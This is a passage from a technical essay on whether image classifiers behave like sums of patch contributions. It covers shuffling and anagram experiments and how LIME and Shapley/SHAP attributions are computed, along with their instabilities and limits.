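Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, and the finer shuffle reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Some of the loss from shuffling comes from the artificial edges between the pieces. When they drew the edges from an 8×8 shuffle over unshuffled photographs, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54 percent, compared with 7 percent when the pieces were actually shuffled. ConvNeXt V2 scored 91 percent with the edges alone and 35 percent with shuffling.

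This is good evidence against the idea that convolutional networks see only texture, but weaker evidence about whether they use the arrangement of parts. The arrangement was not needed to recognize these photographs. People kept 96.5 percent of their accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, although they certainly notice when a cat's head is below its feet. Each piece was about 75 pixels wide, enough for a whole face, and Burgert and colleagues had mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. All the networks in the table kept more than 80 percent of their accuracy, but this doesn't show that they ignore how the parts fit together.

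The drop after the 6×6 shuffle also does not show that a network uses the arrangement of parts. The pieces were about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts would run through all but about 2 percent of BagNet-33's patches. A classifier that only adds up evidence from such patches would probably do badly too.

### The same pieces, two animals

A cleaner test keeps the pieces intact and gives each arrangement its own correct answer. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues made pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one arrangement and, for example, an elephant in the other (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, 2025). They used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they computed one correction to make the picture more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture more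 like an elephant. They then moved the pieces of the second correction back to their original positions and combined the two corrections.

The study tested 86 models on 72 pairs of images covering nine kinds of animal. A pair counts as correct only if the model classifies both images correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 1 percent of the time. A model that gave each piece a fixed score for every class, wherever the piece lay, would compute the same totals for both images, so it would give the same answer twice and never get a pair right. BagNet-33 can tell the two images apart only by patches that cross the boundaries between pieces, and these did not help it much.

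| Model | Trained on | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Class labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |

The last three models are all vision transformers of similar design, so the large differences between them probably come from training. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.4 and 75.0 percent, so a network's accuracy on photographs does not show whether a sum of patches describes it. Training on stylised images greatly increased the preference for shape in the earlier test but made little or no difference to the anagram score.

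A high score is hard to explain unless the network makes some use of the arrangement, but a low score can have other causes. The images look like black paintings on a grey background, and ResNet-50 may simply be bad at recognising paintings. Doshi and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation when they compared the networks' internal features for different pairs of images. In ResNet-50, the features of two images made from the same pieces were more alike at every layer than those of two images made from different pieces, while showing the same animal made only a slight difference at the end. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with captions, shared pieces mattered in the early layers, but only the animal mattered in the last ones.

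Doshi and colleagues also located the step at which DINOv2 combines the pieces. DINOv2 divides an image into a 16×16 grid of patches, which exchange information only through attention. The anagram score dropped sharply when they limited attention in a middle layer to patches at most two positions away in the grid, but it hardly changed when they blocked those patches and allowed only more distant ones. The low-scoring ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

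Doshi and colleagues computed attribution maps for DINOv2 on anagram pairs and rearranged one map in the same way as the pieces. The result did not match the other map, so the same piece had received different attributions in the two images. An explanation that assigns weights to patches may therefore be reasonable for its own image, but its weights cannot be assumed to hold when the patches are rearranged.

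### Limiting communication between patches

The anagrams show that some networks use the arrangement when the task requires it. Murphy's experiment instead tests how much accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on communication between patches. It starts from a small vision transformer with 12 layers and three attention heads per layer. Each head updates every patch using the features of the other patches. The rest of the network processes each patch separately until the end, when it averages the patches and classifies the average.

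Murphy passes each update through a noisy channel and charges the network for using it. An encoder turns the update $\Delta$ for patch $i$ from head $h$ into a normal distribution over a short code $z$. The network draws a code at random from this distribution, and a decoder turns the code back into an update. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{h,i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_{h,i} \mid \Delta_{h,i}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

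The first term is the usual classification error. The second measures how far each distribution is from a fixed standard one. If a distribution matches the standard one, its code is pure noise and carries no information about the other patches. The sum of these distances is an upper limit on the information that passes through the channels, and $\beta$ is the weight given to it. A high $\beta$ leaves the patches almost independent, and setting $\beta$ to zero gives accuracy within about one point of the unmodified transformer.

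With the attention layers removed, the class scores are an average of separate contributions from each patch, much as in BagNet. The contributions within one image are scattered and often extreme, with a range of 100 or more in the logits. This model reached 69.2 percent accuracy, against 78.2 percent for the unmodified transformer. As more information passes between patches, their contributions converge and become less extreme, and accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the information passed.

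At the highest penalty on communication that Murphy examined in detail, only one of the 36 attention heads remained active. It seems to signal that a patch resembles others elsewhere in the image. To check this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places, and the head's signal for that patch became steadily stronger. A head with this apparent function emerged in all three training runs. Repetition is an interaction between patches, because the effect of one patch depends on the presence of others, but it depends little on their arrangement. Shuffling the patches of a striped pattern, for example, leaves it just as repetitive. The first gains from communication are therefore not evidence that the network has started to use the way body parts fit together.

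Communication between patches adds nine points of accuracy for this architecture and dataset. The unmodified transformer does not necessarily get the other 69.2 of its 78.2 points by adding up patches, because the two models were trained separately. It may rely heavily on communication even for photographs that the other model classifies correctly without it. Murphy found that the two models gave similar class probabilities for most images, but similar outputs do not show that the models reached them in the same way.

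Murphy's patches carry a label for their position in the image even in the network without attention, so the lower figure is also not quite the accuracy of unordered patches. That network can learn that blue at the top is probably sky, and shuffling the patches could therefore change its answer. Its output is still an exact sum, but each term depends on both the patch and its position.

In a larger experiment, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) found a larger gap. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes a transformer whose image patches never exchange information and whose output is a weighted sum of patch contributions. The weights come from attention over all the patches, so a patch's contribution still depends on the rest of the picture. The model reached 71.5 percent accuracy on the full ImageNet, compared with 83.6 percent for a strong standard transformer of similar size. Averaging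 neighbouring patches at some stages raised accuracy to 75.0 percent. In a smaller version, replacing this averaging with a learned combination of nearby patches raised accuracy from 65.6 to 75.9 percent. Much of the gap may therefore come from missing slightly larger local features rather than the layout of the whole object.

### Where a sum of patches comes close

Some tasks require little information about how parts are arranged, whichever network performs them. In Burgert and colleagues' per-class ImageNet results, recognition of corn, zebras, spider's webs, stone walls and guacamole was unusually tolerant of the 6×6 shuffle. ResNet-50s trained on satellite images also tolerated shuffling better than those trained on everyday photographs, but smoothing the texture hurt them more. This makes sense for classes such as farmland, which look much the same throughout. Identifying which image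 generator made a picture is an extreme case. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained and tested ResNet-50s on shuffled pictures and got 99.4 percent accuracy with 32-pixel patches and 92.5 percent with 8-pixel patches. A network can still combine shuffled patches in ways other than addition, but the cues here are clearly local.

On photographs of everyday objects, a sum of patches approximates VGG-16 fairly well, as the earlier comparisons with BagNet suggested. ResNet-50 is intermediate, with a low anagram score but stronger interactions than VGG-16. The approximation may still hold for DINOv2 and SigLIP on many photographs with distinctive local cues, but it fails when the same parts could belong to different objects.

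Newer models also cope better without an object's own texture. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) reduced 600 photographs to black shapes on grey, keeping parts of the outline and inner edges. Accuracy fell from 91.0 to 32.2 percent for ResNet-50 and from 91.0 to 65.1 percent for SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP. They then turned the shapes into clear openings in a fogged mirror, showing an unrelated scene. With ten answers to choose from, people identified 69.9 percent of the shapes, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna 51.6 percent and Google's gemini-3.8-flash 79.3 percent. The colours and textures inside the shape belonged to the wrong scene, so Gemini must have used contours. But some of those contours are short enough to fit in a small patch, and this test, unlike the anagrams, cannot distinguish the use of such contours from the use of the whole arrangement.

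## LIME, a linear model fitted around a single input

Brendel and Bethge designed BagNet so that its class scores are an exact sum over patches. A ResNet-50 or a DINOv2 contains no such sum, but LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses linear regression to fit a sum of region contributions that approximates the network's output on altered copies of a single photograph. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so Ribeiro and colleagues could apply it to neural networks, random forests and other classifiers.

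### From a photograph to a list of weights

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels. The usual algorithm, quickshift, treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that lie close together. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) got an average of about 60 superpixels per photograph.

LIME then makes altered copies of the photograph, 1,000 by default. In each copy, every superpixel has a 50% chance of being painted over with its own average colour. The network classifies all the copies, and LIME records the probability it assigns to the class being explained.

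Copies that are closer to the original count for more. If $z_i$ is the list of switches for copy $i$, with 1 for each superpixel present and 0 for each one masked, the copy's proximity weight is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1}, z_i)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between $z_i$ and the list with every switch on, and $\nu$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME finds the constant $b$ and the attributions $w_j$ that minimise

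$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(f(x_i) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output on copy $i$. The first term measures how badly the sum imitates the network, and the second is a penalty that pulls the attributions towards zero. This is a special case of a more general objective, $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, in which $g$ can be any simple model, such as a small decision tree, and $\Omega$ measures its complexity.

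The LIME library that most people use differs from the 2016 paper in almost every detail. The table compares the paper's choices with the library defaults that Garreau and Mardaoui describe.

| Step | Paper | Library default for images |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
| Masked superpixel | Grey | Its own average colour |
| Choice of masks | Random number of superpixels to keep, then a random selection | A coin flip for each superpixel |
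| Distance | Euclidean suggested for images | Cosine, with $\nu = 0.25$ |
| Simplicity | At most $K$ superpixels, chosen by a method called lasso | Penalty with $\lambda = 1$, top five superpixels shown |

In one of the paper's examples, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, giving "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32. The superpixels with positive weights for that label included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. LIME's best-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Explaining an Inception prediction took about ten minutes in 2016. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reported 4.4 seconds for a later version of the network on a modern graphics processor.

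Fitting the probability rather than the logit makes an additive model less suitable. BagNet's logits are sums over patches, but the softmax turns the same change in a logit into a large or small change in probability, depending on the other evidence. LIME's linear model would therefore be inexact even for BagNet.

### A test on classifiers with known features

To test whether LIME identifies the features a classifier uses, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to classifiers for which they already knew those features. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words from any one review. LIME then picked ten words per review, based on 15,000 altered copies of each review. On average, it recovered more than 90 percent of the words the classifier used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

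A simpler method, which repeatedly removed the word with the largest effect, did much worse on the decision trees. Changing one word often has no effect on a tree's answer, so the method often had no basis for choosing a word. LIME has an advantage over occlusion because it removes many words at once and can detect effects that appear only in combination.

However, this test was easy in some respects. The classifiers used the presence of individual words, which is also what LIME switches on and off, whereas no image network takes superpixels as input. The test also scored only which words LIME found, so an explanation could score well even if its weights badly misrepresented how the classifier combined those words.

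Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the switches may not be able to represent what the model uses, as in the earlier example of a model that reacts to sepia tones. With the library's default replacement, a masked region of a sepia photograph is still sepia, so the model's answer would hardly change and every weight would be close to zero. Second, a model may be highly non-linear even near the input, in which case no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. A bad fit would be a useful warning, but the library's usual picture of five highlighted superpixels does not show the fit. Garreau and Mardaoui also point out that LIME is vulnerable to models deliberately built to mislead it.

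### What the weights converge to

Since LIME chooses its masks at random, its weights vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that they settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and derived a formula for those values. It is complicated in general but becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally and the regression has no penalty:

$$w_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

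$\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the network's average output over all random masks, and $\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1]$ is its average over the masks that leave superpixel $j$ visible. Each superpixel is visible half the time, so $\mathbb{E}[f]$ lies midway between the averages with and without it. The weight is therefore just the difference between those two averages:

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

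LIME measures how much a superpixel raises the output, on average, when a random half of the other superpixels are missing. In the earlier two-patch score, $2A + B + 4AB$, patch A adds 2 when B is absent and 6 when B is present, so its weight is the average, 4. Patch B adds 1 or 5, so its weight is 3. These are the weights of the additive model with the least squared error.

The library's default kernel comes fairly close to one of infinite width. A copy with half its superpixels masked has a cosine distance of 0.29 from the original and a proximity weight of about 0.5. Nearly all copies have roughly half their superpixels masked, so they count about equally. With the default settings, the fit is therefore less local than LIME's name suggests. It describes the network's behavior on photographs with roughly half their content painted over, and the original is an outlier among them.

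The formula also implies that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. In the theorem, the number of copies that guarantees convergence contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default width. Garreau and Mardaoui concede that this guarantee is poor, and in practice far fewer copies were enough for the simple models they tested.

### A detector that needs every part

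Suppose a model outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. The shape is present in the input and spans $p$ superpixels, and masking any one of them changes the output to 0. Assume again a wide kernel and no penalty.

All $p$ superpixels are visible in a fraction $1/2^p$ of the copies, so this is the detector's average output. Among the copies that show one particular part of the shape, the other $p - 1$ parts are all visible in a fraction $1/2^{p-1}$. The weight of each part is then

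$$w_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

Superpixels outside the shape make no difference to the average and get a weight of zero. Garreau and Mardaoui derived these weights and checked them on a handwritten digit. In five runs with 1,000 copies, the default penalty and black as the replacement colour, LIME's weights were close to the predicted values.

As a list of features, this explanation is perfect, because it contains every relevant superpixel and no others. As a model of the detector, it is poor. A least-squares fit must match the average output, which gives the constant $b = (1-p)/2^p$. Adding the $p$ weights gives the surrogate's value for the original photograph:

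$$\frac{1-p}{2^p} + \frac{p}{2^{p-1}} = \frac{p+1}{2^p}$$

The correct value is 1. Over the random masks, the surrogate explains a fraction $p/(2^p - 1)$ of the variation in the detector's output (the surrogate's $R^2$).

| Superpixels that the shape covers | Weight of each | Surrogate's value for the photograph | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 67% |
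| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 43% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 16% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.01 | 1% |

With five parts, the surrogate gives 3/16 for the photograph being explained. A reader who saw five weights of 1/16 might reasonably conclude that each part matters little, but masking any one of them changes the detector's output from 1 to 0. With ten parts, the detector would respond to only about one of the 1,000 copies, leaving LIME almost nothing to fit.

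A narrower kernel does not solve the problem, because no weighted sum can express that all the parts are necessary. If the kernel is so narrow that only copies with at most one masked superpixel count, LIME reduces to occlusion. Each part then gets a weight of 1, and the surrogate is correct for the original photograph but predicts −4 when all five parts are masked.

A more flexible surrogate can fit better. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys variants of LIME that use quadratic functions, flexible curves or decision trees. Some of these can express a rule such as "not bad" indicating a positive review. In the detector example, adding a term for every pair of superpixels would raise the variation explained from 43 to 86 percent for three parts, and from 16 to 48 percent for five. But for a photograph with 60 superpixels, this would add 1,770 weights, more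 than the default number of copies can determine.

### The link to Integrated Gradients

LIME needs no access to the network's gradients, but its results can resemble those of Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. Garreau and Mardaoui found the reason by starting with a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, where $x_u$ is the value of pixel $u$. LIME's weight for superpixel $J_j$ then converges to

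$$w_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

where $\xi$ is the photograph and $\bar{\xi}$ is the same photograph with every superpixel masked. This holds for any kernel width.

A deep network is not linear, but one can approximate it by a linear function between $\bar{\xi}$ and $\xi$. Garreau and Mardaoui used the average gradient along the straight line between these two points as the function's coefficients. When this average replaces $\lambda_u$, each term of the formula becomes the Integrated Gradients attribution of one pixel, with the fully masked photograph as the baseline. LIME's weight for a superpixel should then be close to the sum of its pixels' attributions.

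The approximation works well for simple networks but less well for complicated ones. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five superpixels that each method ranked highest, dividing the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same small images, and 0.35 for InceptionV3 on full-size photographs. An overlap of 0.35 means that the two lists typically shared two or three superpixels. Random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05.

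The detector suggests why the link between LIME and Integrated Gradients is weaker for complicated networks. In a smooth version of the detector, the output is the product of $p$ values between 0 and 1, one for each part. Integrated Gradients gives each part $1/p$, so the attributions sum to 1, while LIME gives each part $1/2^{p-1}$. The two methods agree when two parts interact, but with five parts the attributions are 1/5 and 1/16. The methods can therefore give quite different numbers for a network that combines many regions at once, even if both find the same regions. The link also requires a smooth model. A random forest's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients attributes nothing to any feature, whereas LIME still works.

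### Random masks and unstable explanations

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the top 20 superpixels from different runs scored only about 0.4 on the same measure of overlap. Explanations that change this much between runs are not much use for finding faults in a model.

They attribute the failure to almost all the copies having negligible proximity weights. They used the Euclidean distance that the 2016 paper suggests for images but kept the width of 0.25, so masking a single superpixel cuts a copy's weight to about one ten-millionth. The penalty then dominates the regression and pulls all its coefficients towards zero. With the library's cosine distance, a half-masked copy keeps about half its weight, so the failure comes from this combination of settings, not from LIME in general. Lindl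 and colleagues, who kept LIME's defaults, found much better agreement. Across ten runs on each of 100 photographs, the rankings of the top ten superpixels had an average concordance of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings.

To fix this, Tan and colleagues build the preference for nearby copies into the choice of masks, so that every copy counts equally. In one version, GLIME-Binomial, each superpixel stays visible with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Its runs had an overlap of 0.952 with only 128 copies at a width of 0.25. But at this width the formula leaves each superpixel visible with a probability of about 0.9999999. With 50 superpixels and 400 copies, fewer than one run in 400 would mask anything. If the experiments followed the formula, the runs agreed because they all used the unaltered photograph, which contains no information about which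 superpixel matters. The overlap for 128 copies fell to 0.533 when the width was 1, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of masking superpixels, and its overlap was about 0.87 with 128 copies at every width tested. It needs no replacement colour, and its copies are close to the original. But it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, not how the output changes when a region is removed.

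Masking superpixels by coin flip causes a separate problem, even with the default distance. With 50 superpixels, the chance that a copy has five or fewer masked is about two in a billion. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, show the effect on a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a hyena with 99.5 percent probability. As they increased the number of superpixels from 50 to 200, the network's outputs on the copies varied less, LIME's weights became small and nearly uniform, and no region stood out in the heatmap. The detector behaves the same way when finer superpixels cut its shape into more parts.

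Rashid and colleagues draw a probability between 0 and 1 for each copy and keep each superpixel with that probability, so that lightly and heavily masked copies are as common as half-masked ones. This resembles the procedure described in the 2016 paper but not implemented in the library. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the network's outputs covered a wider range, LIME's weights differed more from one another, and the linear model fitted better on average. More varied weights are not necessarily more accurate. The method also multiplies each copy's proximity weight by a correction for how rarely coin flips would produce that copy. The regression therefore still estimates the same average over half-masked photographs, and the explanation is no more local in principle.

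Making the masks more local would not necessarily improve the explanations. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, scored explanations by gradually masking a photograph, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and taking the difference between the average class probabilities. With 400 copies, LIME scored 24.1 percent with coin-flip masks and 15.6 percent with masks that hid at most two regions or left at most two visible. This test masks large parts of the photograph, so it favours explanations fitted to heavily masked copies. A user who wants to know about small changes to the original could reasonably prefer the second kind of mask.

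Agreement between LIME runs also concerns only one network. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) found in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* that heatmaps, including LIME's, agree only weakly across networks that predict equally well.

### The choice of segments

LIME can give weights only to the regions it starts with. In the detector example, if a shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If the boundary moves so that a few pixels of the shape fall into a neighbouring superpixel, both get a weight of 1/2, although neither the model nor the photograph has changed.

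Pihlgren and Främling tested how much such choices matter by combining different segmentations, masks and formulas for the weights in more than 300 ways. The tests used 1,000 photographs and three networks, and took nearly a billion network runs. Segmentation had a larger effect than the formula, which made little difference when there were enough copies. With at least 4,000 random copies, LIME's regression scored 25.8 percent, and simply averaging the outputs of all copies that showed a region scored 25.6 percent. This fits the wide-kernel formula, in which LIME's weight is a difference of averages. With only 50 copies, regression scored 6.8 percent and averaging 16.0 percent, because the regression had to estimate about 50 numbers from 50 results.

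The effect is especially large on scanned documents, where regions of similar colour rarely correspond to meaningful units. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort documents into 16 types and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text. The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability rises as the highest-ranked regions are added to a blank page. The deletion score measures how slowly the probability falls as those regions are removed from the full page.

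| Segments | Agreement between runs | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |

Some of the gain comes from having fewer regions. The grid ignores the text, but it has only 16 cells and gave the most stable explanations. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, agreement between runs fell to 0.615. The text boxes' clear lead in insertion and deletion is better evidence that meaningful regions help. But their linear model left 44 percent of the variation unexplained, so a good choice of regions did not make the network additive.

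The choice of segments can also hide a spurious cue. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier studies found that networks rely on these codes for a quarter to a half of their predictions. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With ordinary SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Someone who checked the classifier with SLIC would probably have missed the problem in most of those 15 documents.

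### What replaces a masked region

By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its average colour, which can hide what a model uses. Suppose a linear model adds up the brightness of the pixels in one superpixel and ignores the rest of the photograph. Painting that superpixel in its average colour leaves the total unchanged, so LIME gives it a weight of zero. Painting it black would give it a nonzero weight, unless it was already black.

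Tan and colleagues compared LIME's default replacement for hidden superpixels with black, white, red, blue and yellow. With more than 2,000 perturbed copies of an image, the overlap between the top superpixels for different replacements stayed below 0.7. Part of this disagreement may be random, because their settings made LIME unstable even when the colour was fixed.

In an example from Lindl and colleagues, InceptionV3 recognised a band-aid in a photograph, but LIME did not rank the band-aid's superpixel first with any of eight replacement colours. They suggest that such failures may occur because the replacement looks too much like the original, or because the outline of the painted region still shows what was there. The network's gradients suggested that the band-aid did matter, although this is weaker evidence than knowing how the network reached its answer.

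The LILI method fills masked regions with realistic content from LaMa, a network trained to repair damaged photographs. In one photograph, LaMa reconstructed the masked rose hips from a thin rim of fruit left outside the mask. LILI therefore widens each mask by a few pixels. With this change, it ranked the band-aid first.

LILI's copies scored 6.7 on a standard measure of how far a set of images departs from real photographs, compared with 30.5 for copies with average colours. The explanations improved less. Lindl and colleagues judged them by cropping each photograph to its most important regions and checking whether the network still recognised the class in a small crop. The average score on 100 photographs, where lower is better, was −1.82 for LILI with masks widened by three pixels and −1.63 for LIME, a small difference compared with the variation between photographs. LILI also took nearly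 three times as long as LIME and was slightly less stable, with a concordance of 0.852.

A fixed colour changes a switched-off superpixel in the same way in every copy of the photograph, but LaMa's fill depends on which other regions are missing, so the same superpixel might become grass in one copy and skin in another. This can help when an object covers two superpixels, since LaMa may remove the object completely only if both are masked. But it also makes superpixels interact in ways that come from LaMa rather than the network under study, and a linear model cannot represent these interactions.

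## Shapley values and the limits proved for them

LIME's weights depend on a kernel width, a penalty and a way of drawing masks, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one setting to another. The weights also may not add up to the network's output. Shapley values come from a fixed formula, always add up to the output, and are provably the only weights with certain reasonable properties. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee based on Shapley values, is now one of the most widely used ways to explain a model's predictions. However, later theorems show that users cannot in general predict from Shapley values what would happen if a feature changed.

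### Dividing a joint payoff

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a payoff that several players earn together. If the players arrive one at a time, each can be credited with the amount their arrival adds to the payoff. This amount depends on who is already there, so a player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of arrival. When the rule is applied to a classifier, the features are the players, the score is the payoff, and a feature arrives when it is unmasked.

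In the two-patch example, the score is $2A + B + 4AB$. If A is added first, it raises the score by 2, and B then raises it by 5. If B is added first, it raises the score by 1, and A then raises it by 6. A's Shapley value is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4, and B's is the average of 5 and 1, which is 3. The two values sum to 7, the score with both patches present.

For $d$ features, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

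$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of features that do not contain $j$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

Integrated Gradients and LIME with a very wide kernel also gave 4 and 3 for the two patches, but LIME and Shapley values can differ when there are more features. In the earlier example of a detector that needs all $p$ of its parts, only the last part added changes the output from 0 to 1. Each part is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of $1/p$, which is more than LIME gives it when there are three or more parts.

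The Shapley values are correct for the original photograph, but they model the detector less well on masked copies. If the detector needs five parts and four are visible, the values of the visible parts sum to 0.8, but the detector outputs 0. If a separate coin flip decides whether each part stays visible, the mean squared error of these sums is nearly nine times that of always predicting the detector's average output.

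Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values by three properties. Local accuracy requires the weights and the constant to add up to the model's output on the input being explained. Missingness requires a weight of zero for any feature already absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its weight is not lower in the second. Using earlier results from game theory, Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive weights with all three properties. Occlusion, for instance, violates local accuracy because its weights for the two patches sum to 11.

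This uniqueness does not seem to be the strong theoretical support for the faithfulness of Shapley values that Deng and colleagues consider it to be. The properties constrain how to divide a score among features, but a network that computes $4AB$ does not divide the score itself, and splitting it evenly between $A$ and $B$ is a convention for reporting the result.

Lundberg and Lee also compared Shapley values with people's judgements. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5, and the other lowers it by 3. Each symptom's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 1. People's answers agreed much better with the Shapley values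 than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that Shapley values are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

The same example shows how easily one can misread a Shapley value. Fever has a positive value, but removing the fever from a patient with both symptoms would raise the score from 2 to 5. If the score for both symptoms were 0 instead of 2, each symptom would have a Shapley value of zero, although removing either one would raise the score by 5. (*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a paper from 2026 that uses formal logic, makes a similar objection with models in which a relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0.)

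### SHAP and its regression form

To use the formula on a real model, one has to decide what $v(S)$ means when the model needs a value for every feature. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output given the features that are known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big]$$

The model's expected output is its population average when no features are known and $f(x)$ when all are known, so SHAP values divide the difference between the two among the features.

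The formula needs $v(S)$ for every set of features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets. Practical versions use a sample. Kernel SHAP, the best-known of these, fits the same kind of linear regression as LIME, but with no penalty and with a different weight for each mask:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of features that mask $z$ leaves visible. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights on all the masks gives exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $d$, which forces the linear model to match the network on the fully masked input and on the original.

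These weights emphasise very different masks from LIME's. With 50 regions, the 50 masks that hide exactly one region have a combined weight about 13 times that of the 126 trillion masks that hide exactly half. LIME's coin flips almost never produce a mask that hides only one region. The two methods can therefore use the same regression software but fit it to the network's outputs on different inputs.

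Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needs fewer model runs than direct sampling of the Shapley formula to reach similar accuracy. Some models allow shortcuts. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. Deep SHAP computes values for the small components of a neural network and passes them backwards from layer to layer. This is fast, but it approximates the network as linear between components.

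### What stands in for an absent feature

The formula for linear models shows how much SHAP depends on the baseline. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. If the baseline is all applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, the SHAP value of income is −20 points. If the baseline is rejected applicants, who earn $30,000 on average, it is +20. Both values are correct, because each compares the applicant's income with a different average. In both cases, an extra thousand dollars would raise the score by 2 points, so the sign of the SHAP value does not indicate whether earning more would raise or lower the score.

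Correlated features cause a separate problem. The definition requires an average over realistic inputs that share the known features, which is hard to estimate. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggest a shortcut that treats the features as independent, keeping the known features and filling in the rest from random members of the population. The most common implementation does the same. This can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a house with eight bedrooms and the floor area of a studio flat. Training doesn't prepare a network for such inputs, so its outputs on them may not be sensible, but they are still included in the average.

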